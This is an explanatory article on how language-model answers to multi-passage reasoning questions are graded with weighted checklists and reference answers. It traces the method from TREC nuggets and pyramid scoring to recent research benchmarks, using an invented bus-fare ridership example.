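# Grading language-model answers to multi-passage reasoning questions with checklists and reference answers

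## What multi-passage questions ask and how a checklist grades them

A multi-passage reasoning question requires combining two or more sources to work out the answer. The sources may be texts, charts or tables, either supplied with the question or found through a search. Developers use these questions to test whether a language model can reason over several documents at once. Because the model replies in free prose, evaluators can't grade it against an answer key of single letters or numbers. They commonly use a checklist of specific criteria instead, and a second language model marks each one as met or not met.

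People answered multi-passage questions in exams long before language models did. In 1973 the College Board added the first "document-based question" to its Advanced Placement US history exam. Students must argue from a set of sources, mostly texts but sometimes also a map, cartoon or chart. One such question in the College Board's *AP United States History Course and Exam Description* (2019) asks for the relative importance of different causes of a historical change. PISA, an international school test, has similar reading tasks. ETS's *PISA 2018 Released Field Trial New Reading Items* (2019) distinguishes among finding a fact in one text, drawing an inference across several, and noticing that two texts conflict and deciding what to do about it.

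### The bus-fare question

An invented case needs all of those skills. A city makes its buses free in January, and the answerer gets three sources:

- A council report says that free fares raised ridership.
- A letter says that a parallel rail line closed on 1 April.
- A chart shows monthly bus riders: 100,000 in December, 104,000 in March and 130,000 in June.

The question is how much of the rise free fares explain.

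Monthly ridership rose by 30,000 between December and June. Only 4,000 of that increase came by March, when the buses were already free. The other 26,000 came after the rail line closed, so the sources do not support crediting the whole rise to free fares. They also do not show that free fares had no effect, and they give no way to split the 26,000 between people who lost their train and people who liked the price. A reader who overlooks the March figure and compares only December with June will see nothing wrong with the council's account.

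A good answer could make this point in many ways, starting with the arithmetic, the closure, or the complaint that the council claims too much. PISA's markers also see varied answers. In one released task, students read forum posts about whether to give aspirin to an injured hen, pick the most reliable reply and explain their choice. Under the ETS marking guide, students get full credit for choosing the owner who asks her vet first, the owner whose hen recovered on aspirin, or the vet, as long as their reason fits. The only reply that earns no credit is the one from a business advertising itself.

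Matching words against an approved answer works poorly here. For example, "Free fares explain the whole rise of 30,000 riders" is wrong but shares most of its vocabulary with a correct answer, while "The surge began once the trains stopped, so the council is overclaiming" is right but shares very little. In *The Great Nugget Recall*, Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025) note more generally that an answer can contain a required fact without sharing any words with the answer key, and that recognizing this takes understanding and inference.

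Answers can also be partly right, as when someone reads the chart correctly but ignores the letter. Voorhees (2003), in *Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions*, observed that graders can mark answers to short factual questions right or wrong, but have to give partial credit when the questions are even slightly more complex.

One problem with giving partial credit through a single overall mark is that the mark is vague. The official essay scale reproduced in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) runs from 1 to 6, and each grade combines argument, evidence, organization and grammar. The top two grades differ by "clear and consistent mastery" against "reasonably consistent mastery". To address this, the paper breaks the scale into four traits and 20 checklist items. Vagueness also caused disagreement in Voorhees's study, where assessors first gave each response a mark out of ten for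 content and another for organization. Two assessors then ranked the same eight sets of responses in different orders, largely because they understood "organization" differently.

The other problem is that, even if every grader agreed, a score of six out of ten for the bus-fare answer would not show whether the model misread the chart or missed the closure. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) give this as a main reason for using separate criteria, because developers can then see which criteria a system fails and work on those.

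### From question to score

The process starts with a reference answer, also called a model answer, that the test's builders accept as good. For the bus-fare question, it reads, "26,000 of the 30,000 extra riders came after the rail closure, so the sources do not support crediting the whole rise to free fares."

The builders write the checklist from the reference answer or alongside it. Each criterion is called an item and usually has a weight, the number of points it is worth. Many papers call the whole list a rubric, although that term is broader. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, distinguish three kinds: a holistic rubric gives one overall judgement, an analytic rubric scores several qualities separately, and an atomic rubric reduces each criterion to a yes-or-no proposition. Zhou and Tan (2026), in *AutoChecklist*, formally define a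 checklist as the atomic kind, a set of yes-or-no questions with optional weights.

Some builders have a language model draft the items. The drafting instructions in *Synergizing Evidence Retrieval and Utilization for Self-Improving Multimodal Scientific Document Reasoning* (2026) normally set a range of one to eight items, with a weight of 3 for whatever the question directly requires and 1 or 2 for supporting details. The bus-fare checklist is about the same in size and scale, with five positively weighted items worth ten points in total and one penalty item that subtracts points for a stated fault.

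The system under test then writes its answer without seeing the checklist. Suppose two systems reply. Answer A says that the council credits free fares, but most of the new riders appeared only after the rail line closed on 1 April, so the sources do not justify crediting free fares with the whole rise. It quotes no figures. Answer B makes the same points and quotes all three chart values, but adds that free fares had no effect.

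Next comes the judge, the language model that decides whether an answer meets each item. Rao and Callison-Burch's software sends the judge each item in a separate request, so that a good impression on one criterion does not leak into the next, and requires a short reason with every verdict. The judge's verdicts here would look like this:

| Item | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports the council's claim | 1 | met | met |
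| Reads the three chart values | 2 | not met | met |
| Reports the rail closure | 1 | met | met |
| Infers that most of the rise followed the closure | 3 | met | met |
| Concludes that the full credit is unsupported | 3 | met | met |
| Penalty: says free fares had no effect | -2 | not met | met |
| **Total out of 10** | | **8** | **8** |

A penalty item is marked "met" when the answer has the fault it describes. In the simplest version of the last step, a program adds up the weights of the items met and divides the total by the ten points available.

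Both answers score 8, so a single overall mark would not distinguish them. The checklist items show that A left out its evidence and B went beyond it. Whoever set the weights decided how many points each fault loses, and others would set them differently. In *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation*, Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues (2026) deduct more for contradicting a required fact than for omitting it, so that a cautious answer outranks a confident wrong one.

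A third answer reads, "As the council reports, free fares raised ridership from 100,000 to 130,000." It is fluent, and every part of it comes from the sources, but it earns one point out of ten. It fails the chart item because it misses the March value, and it gives neither the inference nor the conclusion, which are together worth six points.

*ExecRubrics* (2026) notes, however, that a weighted sum treats items as contributing independently to the score, and the items in the bus-fare checklist do not. Suppose a model misreads the March bar as 124,000 and loses the 2 points for the chart. It will then probably infer that most of the rise came before the closure, accept the council's claim, and lose 6 more points. An evaluator may think it fair to deduct 8 of the 10 points for one misreading, since the final answer is wrong, but the total overstates how many separate errors the model made.

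Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues point out that a flat list of yes-or-no checks also does not naturally express "any two of these seven examples will do" or the requirement that the steps of a process come in the right order. They let the checklist's builders write down that structure first and then convert it by fixed rules into plain checks, because judges mark plain checks more consistently.

There is also evidence that checklist items matter less than they seem to. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) had language models grade answers to 24 open-ended exam questions and found that removing the criteria and levels, while keeping the official answer, made no measurable difference. Zhou and Tan, who build checklist software, cite a 2025 finding by Furuhashi and colleagues that checklists do not help consistently. If Lin's result carries over to multi-passage questions,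 separate items may do little to improve the overall grading, and the best argument for them is that they show which part of an answer failed.

### Marking guides, nuggets and pyramids

None of these parts is new. The oldest is the marking guide, which human examiners write and apply. The guide in the College Board's *AP United States History Sample Student Responses and Scoring Commentary Set 1* (2025) has seven possible points for the document-based question. Students earn each point independently unless otherwise noted, and the booklet also includes sample essays with commentary on their marks.

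Computer scientists arrived at something similar through TREC, the Text Retrieval Conference, where the US standards agency NIST compares search and question-answering systems on shared tasks. According to NIST's *Overview*, the main task of the 2003 question-answering track had three types of question, which called for single facts, lists and definitions, and evaluated each type separately. No short string could answer a definition question such as "Who is Colin Powell?"

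Voorhees had worked out a method in a pilot with 25 definition questions. After the disappointing marks out of ten, she had each assessor write a list of "information nuggets" for each question. A nugget is a fact for which the assessor can decide, yes or no, whether a response contains it. The assessor also marked as vital the nuggets that a good definition must include. For "Who is Christopher Reeve?" the list had six nuggets, three of them vital: his work as an actor, his accident, and his treatment. The response in her worked example contained two of the three vital nuggets, for a recall of 2/3. This time the two assessors' scores ranked the eight sets of responses in the same order, except that two nearly tied sets were swapped.

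Nuggets replaced the impression mark with separately marked facts, much as marking guides do for essays. Voorhees does not mention examiners, but two decades later Farzi and Dietz (2024), in *Pencils Down! Automatic Rubric-based Evaluation of Retrieve/Generate Systems*, compared splitting up an information need to designing a rubric for essays.

Voorhees's scheme had no penalty items. Assessors could not count every claim in a response, so she instead penalized length beyond an allowance of 100 characters per nugget found. A false statement therefore lowered a system's score no more than a harmless, irrelevant one of the same length.

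The split between vital and non-vital nuggets caused a more immediate problem. Systems got no direct credit for non-vital nuggets, and some questions had only one vital nugget. For the question about the F16 fighter, the only vital nugget was "First F16s built in 1974", so a response without that fact scored zero whatever else it contained. Lin and Demner-Fushman (2006) reported in *Will Pyramids Built of Nuggets Topple Over?* that the median score across all submissions was zero on 41 of the 64 questions graded this way in 2004.

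Their fix came from research on automatic summaries. In *The Pyramid Method*, Nenkova, Passonneau and McKeown note that summaries with different content can be equally good. They break several human-written summaries of the same material into units of content and weight each unit by how many writers included it, with the most widely chosen units at the top of the pyramid. Lin and Demner-Fushman applied the idea to nuggets by asking nine more people which ones were vital. A nugget's weight became the number of votes it got, divided by the highest number any nugget got for that question.

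The combined weights matched individual assessors' opinions better than the official labels did. On the 2003 data, the average agreement between system rankings rose from 0.896 to 0.936, where 1 means an identical order. Most of the gain came from adding a second assessor. TREC adopted the method in 2006, and Dang and Lin found in *Different Structures for Evaluating Answers to Complex Questions* that combining judgements this way made the evaluation more stable.

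Checklists took the idea of graded weights from the pyramids, but they don't always base the weights on how many people agreed. In ResearcherBench, a test of AI research assistants that Rao and Callison-Burch reuse, experienced AI researchers designed the 931 weighted items for 65 questions. The weights run from 1 for a nice-to-have to 3 for a core finding, and they reflect the designers' view of what matters. The bus-fare weights are also based on a judgment of importance, not a count of votes.

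The labor required held the older methods back. Shapira, Gabay and colleagues report in *Crowdsourcing Lightweight Pyramids for Manual Summary Evaluation* that researchers considered the pyramid method very reliable but used cheaper, less thorough ones because it was expensive and required experts. Pradeep and colleagues report that at TREC 2024, NIST's assessors needed about two and a half hours per question to write a list of nuggets by hand, and then had to mark every answer against it.

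Language models took over much of that work. In the fully automatic version that Pradeep and colleagues tested, a model reads the relevant passages, builds a list of up to 30 nuggets, labels each as "vital" or "okay", and keeps the top 20. It then marks every answer against the list. The resulting system rankings agreed well with human ones, but agreement on individual questions was much weaker.

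Researchers still disagree about how much of the work people should do. Farzi and Dietz want human judges to decide what a good answer must address and a language model to do the grading. In *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Dietz defends the same division and warns that some common arrangements anchor the experts and reduce their review to rubber-stamping. The TREC 2024 assessors may have avoided this problem. They still spent about an hour on each question when they edited machine-drafted nuggets instead of writing their own, which Pradeep and colleagues take as a sign of real deliberation.

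The nuggets have changed less than the way they are marked. For the TREC question of how African rulers contributed to the triangle trade, the automatically generated list includes entries such as "African rulers exchanged slaves for firearms". The model drew these from the retrieved passages, so an answer can satisfy them by repeating a passage. On the bus-fare checklist, by contrast, six of the ten points are for statements that appear in none of the three sources.

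## Writing the reference answer and drawing checklist items from it

The builders can't copy the two most valuable bus-fare items from the sources, so someone has to work out the answer first. The reference answer records the result, and any mistake or odd emphasis in it can end up in the items.

### Where reference answers come from

Some builders ask experts to write reference answers for the test. For *Xpertbench*, ByteDance Seed (2026) asked professionals in fields such as finance, law and medicine for problems from their own work, each with an answer of the standard they would expect. Such answers address exactly the question on the test, but experts need a long time to write them. Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2025) say in *EXPERTLONGBENCH* that a proficient lawyer needs more than ten hours to summarize one complex court case. Builders therefore have a strong reason to stop at one reference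 per question. If they do, anything the writer overlooked is missing from the standard.

Published expert work is a cheaper source. *DeepResearch Bench II* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) started from review articles that experts had typically spent weeks or months writing, and that reviewers and editors had checked. Because the experts weren't answering the test question and chose their own scope, readers and cut-off date, a good article can contain plenty that a good answer doesn't need. Li and colleagues therefore state the period to cover whenever a topic changes quickly. They also leave out articles whose findings depend on physical experiments or complicated data mining, since nobody could reach those conclusions by reading. Another drawback is that the system under test may find the published article online.

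The third option is to let a model write the reference. *DeepResearch Bench*, an earlier and separate test, has 100 tasks for "deep research" systems, which search the web and write long reports. According to Meituan's LongCat team (2026), in *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report*, Google's Gemini Deep Research generated the reference reports in April 2025. A judge scores the new report and the reference on the same criteria, and the final score is:

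100 × new report's score / (new report's score + reference's score)

A report as good as the reference therefore scores 50. The LongCat team's own system scored 55.25, which means its raw score was roughly 23% higher than the reference's.

A mediocre reference does little harm in this formula because it is only a fixed point for comparing systems. It would do more harm as a source of required facts. Several systems had surpassed the Gemini reports by September 2026, so checklist items drawn from those reports would grade stronger systems against a weaker system's errors and omissions.

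### What builders use the reference for

Builders can use a reference as a quarry, breaking it into separate claims and turning each claim into an item. They can also use it as a standard for comparison, in which case it stays in use until the marking and the judge compares each response, or parts of it, with the reference. (Whether the judge should see the whole reference beside a finished checklist is a separate choice.)

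A third use of the reference answer is to test the checklist. The builders grade the answer as if a system had submitted it. A good answer should earn full marks, so any lost point means either the answer or a checklist item needs work.

The bus-fare reference fails this check. It earns 1 point for reporting the closure, 3 for the inference and 3 for the conclusion, but it omits the council's claim and the three chart values. It therefore scores 7 out of 10, one point less than Answers A and B.

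The check shows only that the reference answer and the checklist are inconsistent, so the builders have to decide whether a good answer should quote the chart. They need a longer reference if it should, and otherwise they should drop or loosen the chart item.

Passing the check doesn't prove much either, because items drawn from a reference will nearly always fit it, even those based on its digressions. The check usually catches claims that a model invented while drafting the items, but it tends to miss true claims that are irrelevant to the question.

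### CLEAR: comparing the answer with the reference item by item

Ruan and colleagues use the reference mainly as a standard for comparison. Their test, ExpertLongBench, has 1,050 problems in 11 tasks, from writing clinical notes to describing molecules. In the task closest to a multi-passage question, a model reads the documents from a court case, which average 113,745 tokens (words or pieces of words), and writes a summary for lawyers. This task has 100 cases, and the human-written reference summaries average 1,778 tokens.

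All 100 cases share one checklist of 26 items, which took experts more than ten hours to create. Each item names a kind of information, such as the cause of action or the remedy sought. The correct details differ from case to case, so the grader needs each case's reference to check them.

The scoring method, CLEAR, works in four steps:

1. OpenAI's GPT-4o reads the reference and extracts everything that bears on each item. If it finds nothing, it returns "N/A".
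2. Qwen2.5-72B, a cheaper model with downloadable weights, does the same with the response under test.
3. GPT-4o, now acting as judge, compares the two extracts for each item. It decides whether the response's extract contains everything in the reference's extract, and whether the reverse holds.
4. A program turns these decisions into scores.

For a checklist of *n* items, the scores are:

- **Precision** = items where the reference contains everything the response says / *n*
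- **Recall** = items where the response contains everything the reference says / *n*
- **Accuracy** = items where both are true / *n*
- **F1** = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the reference says that the plaintiffs sought an injunction and damages. A response that mentions only damages passes this item for precision but not recall, because it adds nothing to the reference but omits the injunction. A response that lists an injunction, damages and legal fees passes for recall but not precision, because the reference doesn't mention legal fees. If a response passes 10 of the 26 items for precision and 5 for recall, its precision is 0.38, its recall is 0.19 and its F1 is 0.26. The program calculates F1 for each response and then averages the scores over the task.

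Ruan and colleagues tested the parts of this process separately. In human and automatic checks on the legal summaries and clinical notes, GPT-4o's extracts from the references scored above 90% for faithfulness and coverage. Qwen's extracts averaged an F1 of 90.1% over four tasks when scored against GPT-4o's. To test the judging step, they compared GPT-4o's verdicts with those of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, was 0.81 on the legal summaries and between 0.85 and 0.89 on three other tasks.

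Those kappas are high, but they measure agreement between models, which could both make the same mistake. The evidence is also weakest for long inputs, which matter most for multi-passage questions. When Ruan and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with other judges, the new scores correlated least with GPT-4o's on the two legal tasks, which have the longest inputs.

The main result is that models cover topics much more often than they get them right. Models produced content for more than 67% of the aspects that the checklists required, but the best average F1 was 26.8%, from Gemini 2.0 Flash. No model scored above 16.5% on the legal summaries. On a task about companies' environmental and social reports, higher coverage was associated with lower F1. A judge who checked only whether a summary mentioned some remedy, right or wrong, would have passed many bad summaries.

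Some of that gap comes from the scoring rule, though. An item fails on recall if the response leaves out one detail of a long extract, so an F1 of 26.8% doesn't mean that about three-quarters of the content was false. The later conference version of *ExpertLongBench* tested 15 models instead of 11, and the best score rose to 33.4%, achieved by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google has since replaced both top-scoring models.

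### DeepResearch Bench II: items from expert articles

CLEAR keeps the correct content in the reference answer until grading, whereas Li and colleagues write it into the checklist items. One of their example items requires a report to attribute small cities' loss of labor to a mismatch in job structure. A vaguer item might have required only reasons for the loss, and a judge who didn't know the subject could have accepted any plausible one.

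They looked for openly licensed expert articles on questions like those in the first DeepResearch Bench, and kept 132 articles in 22 fields. Each article became one research task with its own checklist, in four stages:

1. A language model read the article and drafted both the task and the items.
2. The judge marked the article against its own checklist. If the article met fewer than 90% of the items on information recall or on analysis, the model had probably invented some, so it started again.
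3. Human annotators removed illogical and redundant items and clarified ambiguous ones.
4. Experts in each field reviewed everything. They looked for items that were true to the article but not essential to the task, for remaining inventions, and for missing criteria. They also made sure that each analysis item required reasoning and not just a fact to look up.

The result was 9,430 yes-or-no items, about 71 per task. The experts spent more than 400 hours on the last stage, or roughly three hours per task and two and a half minutes per item. That is probably enough time to check an item against the article, but it seems short for debating whether a good report could leave the item out.

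A system's score is the share of items its report meets. In the first results, OpenAI's Deep Research, running on o3, led with 45.4%, followed by Gemini 3 Pro Deep Research with 44.6%. The OpenAI system met 89% of the items on presentation, 50% on analysis and 40% on information recall.

Scores have risen since, although they are hard to compare directly. In September 2026, with GPT-5.5 as the judge instead of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the LongCat team reported 51.35% for its own system, 48.18% for Claude's research product, 47.16% for ChatGPT's and 46.72% for Gemini's. When the benchmark's maintainers re-marked older reports with GPT-5.5, the o3 system's score fell from 45.4% to 43.0% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 44.6% to 41.4%. The re-marking covered only text, so the change of judge may not account for the whole drop. The highest score found is 56.1%, on Mercor's undated *DeepResearch Bench II* leaderboard,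 which uses a slightly smaller set of 130 tasks and 9,287 items.

These totals are a weak measure of how well models answer questions with supplied sources, because many of the lost marks are for information that a system failed to find on the web. A model that already has the council report, the letter and the chart can't fail in that way. The method of building the checklist applies much better to such questions, since builders could put a reference answer for a fixed set of passages through the same four stages.

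### Xpertbench and ResearchQA

In *Xpertbench*, an expert writes the question and the reference answer, and Claude Opus 4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro drafts checklist items from both. The same expert or another one then turns the draft into the final checklist and weights each item from 1 to 10. At least one more expert in the field reviews the facts, wording and weights, and senior experts spot-check about 30% of the tasks.

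Here the person who revises the items often also wrote the question, so they know which parts of the reference matter, while an outside expert reading a review article has to guess. But someone who has just written an answer may find it hard to imagine a different good one, so the second reviewer is important. The finished test has 1,346 tasks with an average of 17 items. The best model scored about 66% overall, but results varied widely by field. GPT-5.4 scored 84.65% in finance and 42.84% in science and engineering.

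ResearchQA is much larger and has shorter checklists. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (Mei, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports that it has about 21,400 questions from 75 research fields, with about 7.5 checklist items per question. Some items come from survey papers and others from a model's own knowledge. Survey papers suit this purpose because their writers have already combined many studies. The model's items can add points the survey missed, but no expert text supports them.

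Scores on ResearchQA are higher. *Dr.Credit* (2026) lists 79.2 for OpenAI Deep Research, 75.3 for Perplexity and 68.5 for Gemini. In the same table, Gemini ranks first of the three on DeepResearch Bench, so the choice of test can change the ranking.

| Test | Reference | Who drafts the items | Items per question | Best score found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExpertLongBench | Human-written answer | Experts, one list per task | 5 to 41 | 33.4% (F1) |
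| DeepResearch Bench II | Published expert article | Model, then annotators and experts | About 71 | 56.1% |
| Xpertbench | Expert answer written for the test | Model, then experts | About 17 | About 66% |
| ResearchQA | Survey paper, plus a model's knowledge | Not stated in the works cited here | About 7.5 | 79.2% |

In the last three tests, scores fall as checklists get longer. Longer checklists are plausibly harder, because the more items builders take from one text, the more they have to rely on its minor details. But the tests also differ in their questions, judges and systems, so the pattern is only suggestive.

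### When a good answer differs from the reference

The main objection to drawing checklist items from a reference answer is that an item copied from one good answer can penalize other good answers. *ResearchRubrics* (2026), another test of research systems, notes in its abstract that responses to such tasks "admit many valid solutions".

This is easy to do by accident. Suppose the builders turn the bus-fare reference into the item "States that 26,000 of the 30,000 extra riders came after the rail closure". One response says that ridership had grown by only 4,000 when the trains stopped, and that the big jump came afterward. Its figure and its inference are both correct, but a strict judge would fail it for omitting the number 26,000. The actual checklist instead requires the inference that *most* of the rise followed the closure.

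Another response might point out that the chart shows only one year, so some of the increase between December and June could be seasonal. That is a sound reason not to attribute the whole rise to free fares, but the reference doesn't include it. If the response never mentions the rail closure, it loses 4 of the 10 points. This time the loss seems fair, because the question included a letter about the closure and the response didn't use it.

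So the objection has less force when the test supplies the sources, which limit what an answer can draw on. Builders can then defend an item by showing that an answer without it has overlooked or misread a source. Open web research has no such limit. One DeepResearch Bench II task, on managing investment portfolios, asked for a review of classical theories, methods using AI and several other topics. The LongCat team's report lost marks partly for leaving out Treynor, who has a measure of investment performance named after him, and CPPI, a rule for rebalancing a portfolio. A reviewer might well want both included, but another expert could write a respectable review without them.

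Li and colleagues interpret scores below 50% as a substantial gap between current systems and human experts, but the objection weakens that interpretation. The expert article does well on the checklist because the checklist was drawn from it and the builders discarded draft checklists on which it scored badly. A second expert writing independently on the same question would probably miss many of the 71 items too. Without that expert's score, it is hard to say how far a score of 45% is from expert performance. Comparisons between systems are more reliable because any system can miss an arbitrary item, although one that happens to write like the reference would still have an advantage.

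CLEAR's scores depend on what the reference writer chose to include. A response loses recall if it omits something in the human summary, and it loses precision if it adds something the writer left out, even when the addition is a remedy the model reported correctly.

*Xpertbench* rejects questions whose grading would depend on subjective preference. This makes the grades easier to defend, but it also removes some questions on which experts would reasonably disagree.

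When the LongCat team builds training tasks from articles, it can check factual items against other sources. A program searches for pages other than the original article and keeps an item only if one of them fully supports it. Items with partial support go back for revision, and the rest are dropped. This guards against facts that only one article contains, but it doesn't show that an answer needs the fact, since many well-documented facts are irrelevant to the question.

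Other checklist builders don't rely on a single text. Mei and colleagues have an AI agent search for facts, requirements and common mistakes, and then turn what it finds into items. One example item checks for substance by requiring at least two efficient methods for a certain computation, but leaves open which two. *RubricAtlas* (2026) mines expert reports for criteria that apply to a whole type of report. *DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) takes 44,102 items for 144 questions from trees of related knowledge built from Wikipedia. This replaces one author's selection with Wikipedia's, and a good answer seems unlikely to need all of the roughly 300 items per question. The best of the 16 systems tested reached 57.04% coverage.

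The checklist can also be secondary. According to *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026), GDPval, a test of professional tasks, relies mainly on blinded comparisons between two pieces of work and uses its detailed rubrics only to guide the comparison. This lets a grader prefer an answer that takes an unexpected approach, but the result doesn't show which part of the losing answer failed.

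The pyramid method dealt with the objection more directly, by drawing on several human summaries. Writing several references is slow when each takes ten hours, but even one extra answer would help, because the builders could mark it against the checklist they drew from the first. If a second expert had written Answer A for the bus-fare question, it would have lost two points for quoting no figures, and the builders would have had to decide whether a good answer needs them.

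## Writing and checking the checklist

Once the builders are satisfied with the reference answer, they break it into checklist items. The wording of each item determines what earns credit. For example, a builder could turn the same sentence of the reference into either "Discusses the rail closure" or "Infers that most of the rise followed the closure". An answer to the bus-fare question that mentions the closure only to call it irrelevant would satisfy the first item but not the second.

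### Five rules for items

Five rules come up repeatedly in guidance for item writers and in studies of faulty checklists. Applied to the bus-fare question, they look like this:

| Rule | Weak version | Repaired version |
|---|---|---|
| Check one thing | "Reports the council's claim and the rail closure" | One item for the claim and another for the closure |
| State the expected fact | "Says when most of the rise happened" | "Says that most of the rise followed the rail closure" |
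| Avoid overlap | "Says that most of the rise followed the closure" and "Says that ridership grew faster after March" | Only the item about the closure |
| Separate required from optional | Every item is worth 2 points | 3 points for the conclusion, 1 for reporting the council's claim |
| Penalize likely errors | "Makes no false claims" | "Says that free fares had no effect", worth -2 points |

An item that checks several things forces the judge to give all the points or none. Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, measured the effect in medical tests. They split each item that listed several requirements into separate items that shared its points equally, then had the same judge mark the same answers again. In one of the tests, HealthBench Professional (525 conversations and 1,135 physician-written items), splitting the "all of the following" items raised scores by 18.9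 percentage points in the conversations that contained them, because answers now earned partial credit. Splitting "at least one of the following" items lowered scores by 8 to 16 points, because an answer that met a single option no longer got full marks.

The effect on the whole test was much smaller because most conversations had no bundled items. Splitting every bundle lowered the scores of six models by 0.6 to 2.9 points and did not change their ranking. Bundling therefore matters more for judging a single answer than for comparing systems.

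Splitting a bundled item isn't always an improvement. Dixit and Hosseini acknowledge that the item's author may have meant "all of" literally. The bus-fare checklist, for example, gives 2 points for reading all three chart values. An answer that quotes December and June but overlooks March makes the mistake the question is meant to catch, yet it would gain 1.3 points if the builders split the item equally.

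*Modality Maturity Index* (Patel, Hupkes and Strader, 2026) explains the rule about stating the expected fact most fully, in its writing guidelines. The benchmark tests whether models can take in and produce text, images, audio, video and documents. Its checklist items never just name a topic for the answer to address. For example, "Identifies the breed of the dog" is a bad item, and "Identifies the dog as an Australian Shepherd or Miniature American Shepherd" is a good one, because the judge can mark it without working out the breed or relying on its own knowledge.

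This matters even more when finding the expected fact takes reasoning. To mark the item "Says when most of the rise happened", a judge would have to read the chart, find the closure date in the letter and do the subtraction, so it could make the same mistake as the system it is grading.

A stated fact can also be too narrow, as the figure of 26,000 would be in the bus-fare checklist. Patel and colleagues tell writers to list acceptable alternatives. One of their items asks for at least two advantages of hybrid cars, "such as" better fuel efficiency or less worry about range. They also want writers to date facts that change over time, so an item about the marathon world record should give the record as of a particular month. Builders who supply a fixed set of sources still need to list alternatives but rarely need to date facts.

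Even with these guidelines, the items had gaps. Patel and colleagues compared the judge's verdicts with those of people who graded the outputs without seeing the checklist, then examined a small sample of disagreements. When only the judge rejected an output, the usual reason was that the request had several right answers and the items didn't allow for all of them. When only the judge accepted an output, most cases involved an edited image or video that strayed from the original. The checklists probably had no item to catch this fault, because the guidelines banned items that the judge could check only by looking at the user's original file. For a multi-passage question, the equivalent of a banned item would be "Agrees with the letter". A builder can avoid the problem by copying the relevant fact into the item, as in "Says that the rail line closed on 1 April".

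To find overlapping items, a builder can remove one and see whether anything changes apart from the points. This test comes from *RIFT* (Qi, Dickens and colleagues, 2026), a classification of checklist faults. *RIFT* doesn't count two items as overlapping just because one depends on the other. For example, code has to compile before it can pass its tests, but the two checks still measure different things. Likewise, the bus-fare inference and conclusion should both stay, because an answer could state that most of the rise followed the closure and still accept the council's claim.

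A checklist can weight its items badly even when every item is sound. A revised version of RIFT gives the example of a memo that must recommend whether to freeze a project for outside review. The faulty checklist awards 5 points each for the filename, a reported measurement and clear headings, but only 1 for the recommendation, so a memo with no recommendation can still score 15 out of 16. Qi and colleagues suggest calculating the score of an answer that fails the core requirement but meets all the others. On the bus-fare checklist, an answer with no conclusion about whether the council is right could still score 7 out of 10, so a builder might reasonably raise the conclusion's weight.

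Penalty items work best when they name a specific error. "Makes no false claims" would require the judge to check every sentence against every source, and would leave unclear how many mistakes are too many. "Says that free fares had no effect" describes a mistake that a careful reader might well make after noticing the closure. Builders should also avoid accidentally penalizing the same fault twice. An answer that credits free fares with the whole rise already loses the 3 points for the conclusion, so a penalty for the same claim makes sense only if builders want a wrong conclusion to lose more points than a missing one.

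Bundled penalties also make grading harsher. If a penalty applies to any of four errors, an answer with just one of them gets the full deduction. Over half of the "at least one of" items in MentalHealthBench, another test that Dixit and Hosseini examined, were penalties. Splitting all the bundled items in that test raised most models' scores, by up to 1.75 points.

### How experts wrote ResearchRubrics

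*ResearchRubrics* shows what it takes to write a large set of items entirely by hand. It has 101 questions for AI research systems, on subjects ranging from history to consumer purchases. Three experts worked on each question in sequence:

1. The first wrote the question and a draft checklist.
2. The second reviewed them and sent them back for changes until both experts approved.
3. The third reviewed the result independently and made final adjustments.

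"Expert" here means someone with a strong background in science or engineering who is good at designing tasks. The participants picked subjects they knew but weren't necessarily specialists in them. No model drafted any of the items, because the builders worried that reviewers would anchor on a model's draft.

The experts produced 2,593 items, between 20 and 43 per question. The project took more than 2,800 hours, or about 28 hours per question and over an hour per item. The final expert reviewers for DeepResearch Bench II spent about two and a half minutes on each item, but they were checking existing drafts.

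Each item has a weight from -5 to 5. Items worth 4 or 5 points are mandatory because an answer without them is fundamentally flawed. Those worth 1 to 3 are optional and separate a strong answer from an adequate one. Negative weights run from -1 for a minor tangent to -5 for an error that makes the answer harmful or invalidates its reasoning. Distinguishing mandatory from optional items helps in interpreting the results, since a total of 60% could mean that an answer lacks something essential or that it is sound but unpolished.

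The builders also tested how the wording affected the judge. Nine experts and Gemini 2.5 Pro marked the answers of three research systems. The table shows how well Gemini's verdicts matched the experts' when each item was marked either met or not met. The measure is F1 averaged over the two verdicts, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| System that wrote the answers | Items without examples | Items with short examples | Items expanded by a model |
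|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.696 | 0.724 | 0.508 |
| Gemini | 0.733 | 0.760 | 0.564 |
| OpenAI | 0.709 | 0.721 | 0.528 |

Adding short examples in brackets, such as the name of a relevant study or policy, improved agreement by 1 to 3 points. Having a model rewrite the items with extra qualifiers and examples reduced agreement by about 20 points.

*ResearchRubrics* suggests that the rewriting changed the items' meaning and emphasis. If so, some of the loss may come from comparing verdicts on different requirements, since the experts could have been marking "mentions a relevant policy" while the judge marked something stricter. The loss would still be a good reason not to let a model expand finished items unsupervised, but it would be weaker evidence that longer items are inherently harder to mark.

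### Whether models can write checklists

Most projects can't spend an hour on each item, so many builders ask a model to write the checklist. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measures how much this reduces judging accuracy. The test has 1,147 comparisons, each with an instruction, two responses and a human verdict on which is better. Two annotators independently wrote a checklist for each instruction without seeing the responses, and a senior reviewer merged the two checklists into one with 2 to 10 yes-or-no items. Model judges then picked the better response with no checklist, with one they had written themselves, or with the human one. The table gives the percentage of correct picks for four of the judges.

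| Judge | No checklist | Its own checklist | Human checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |

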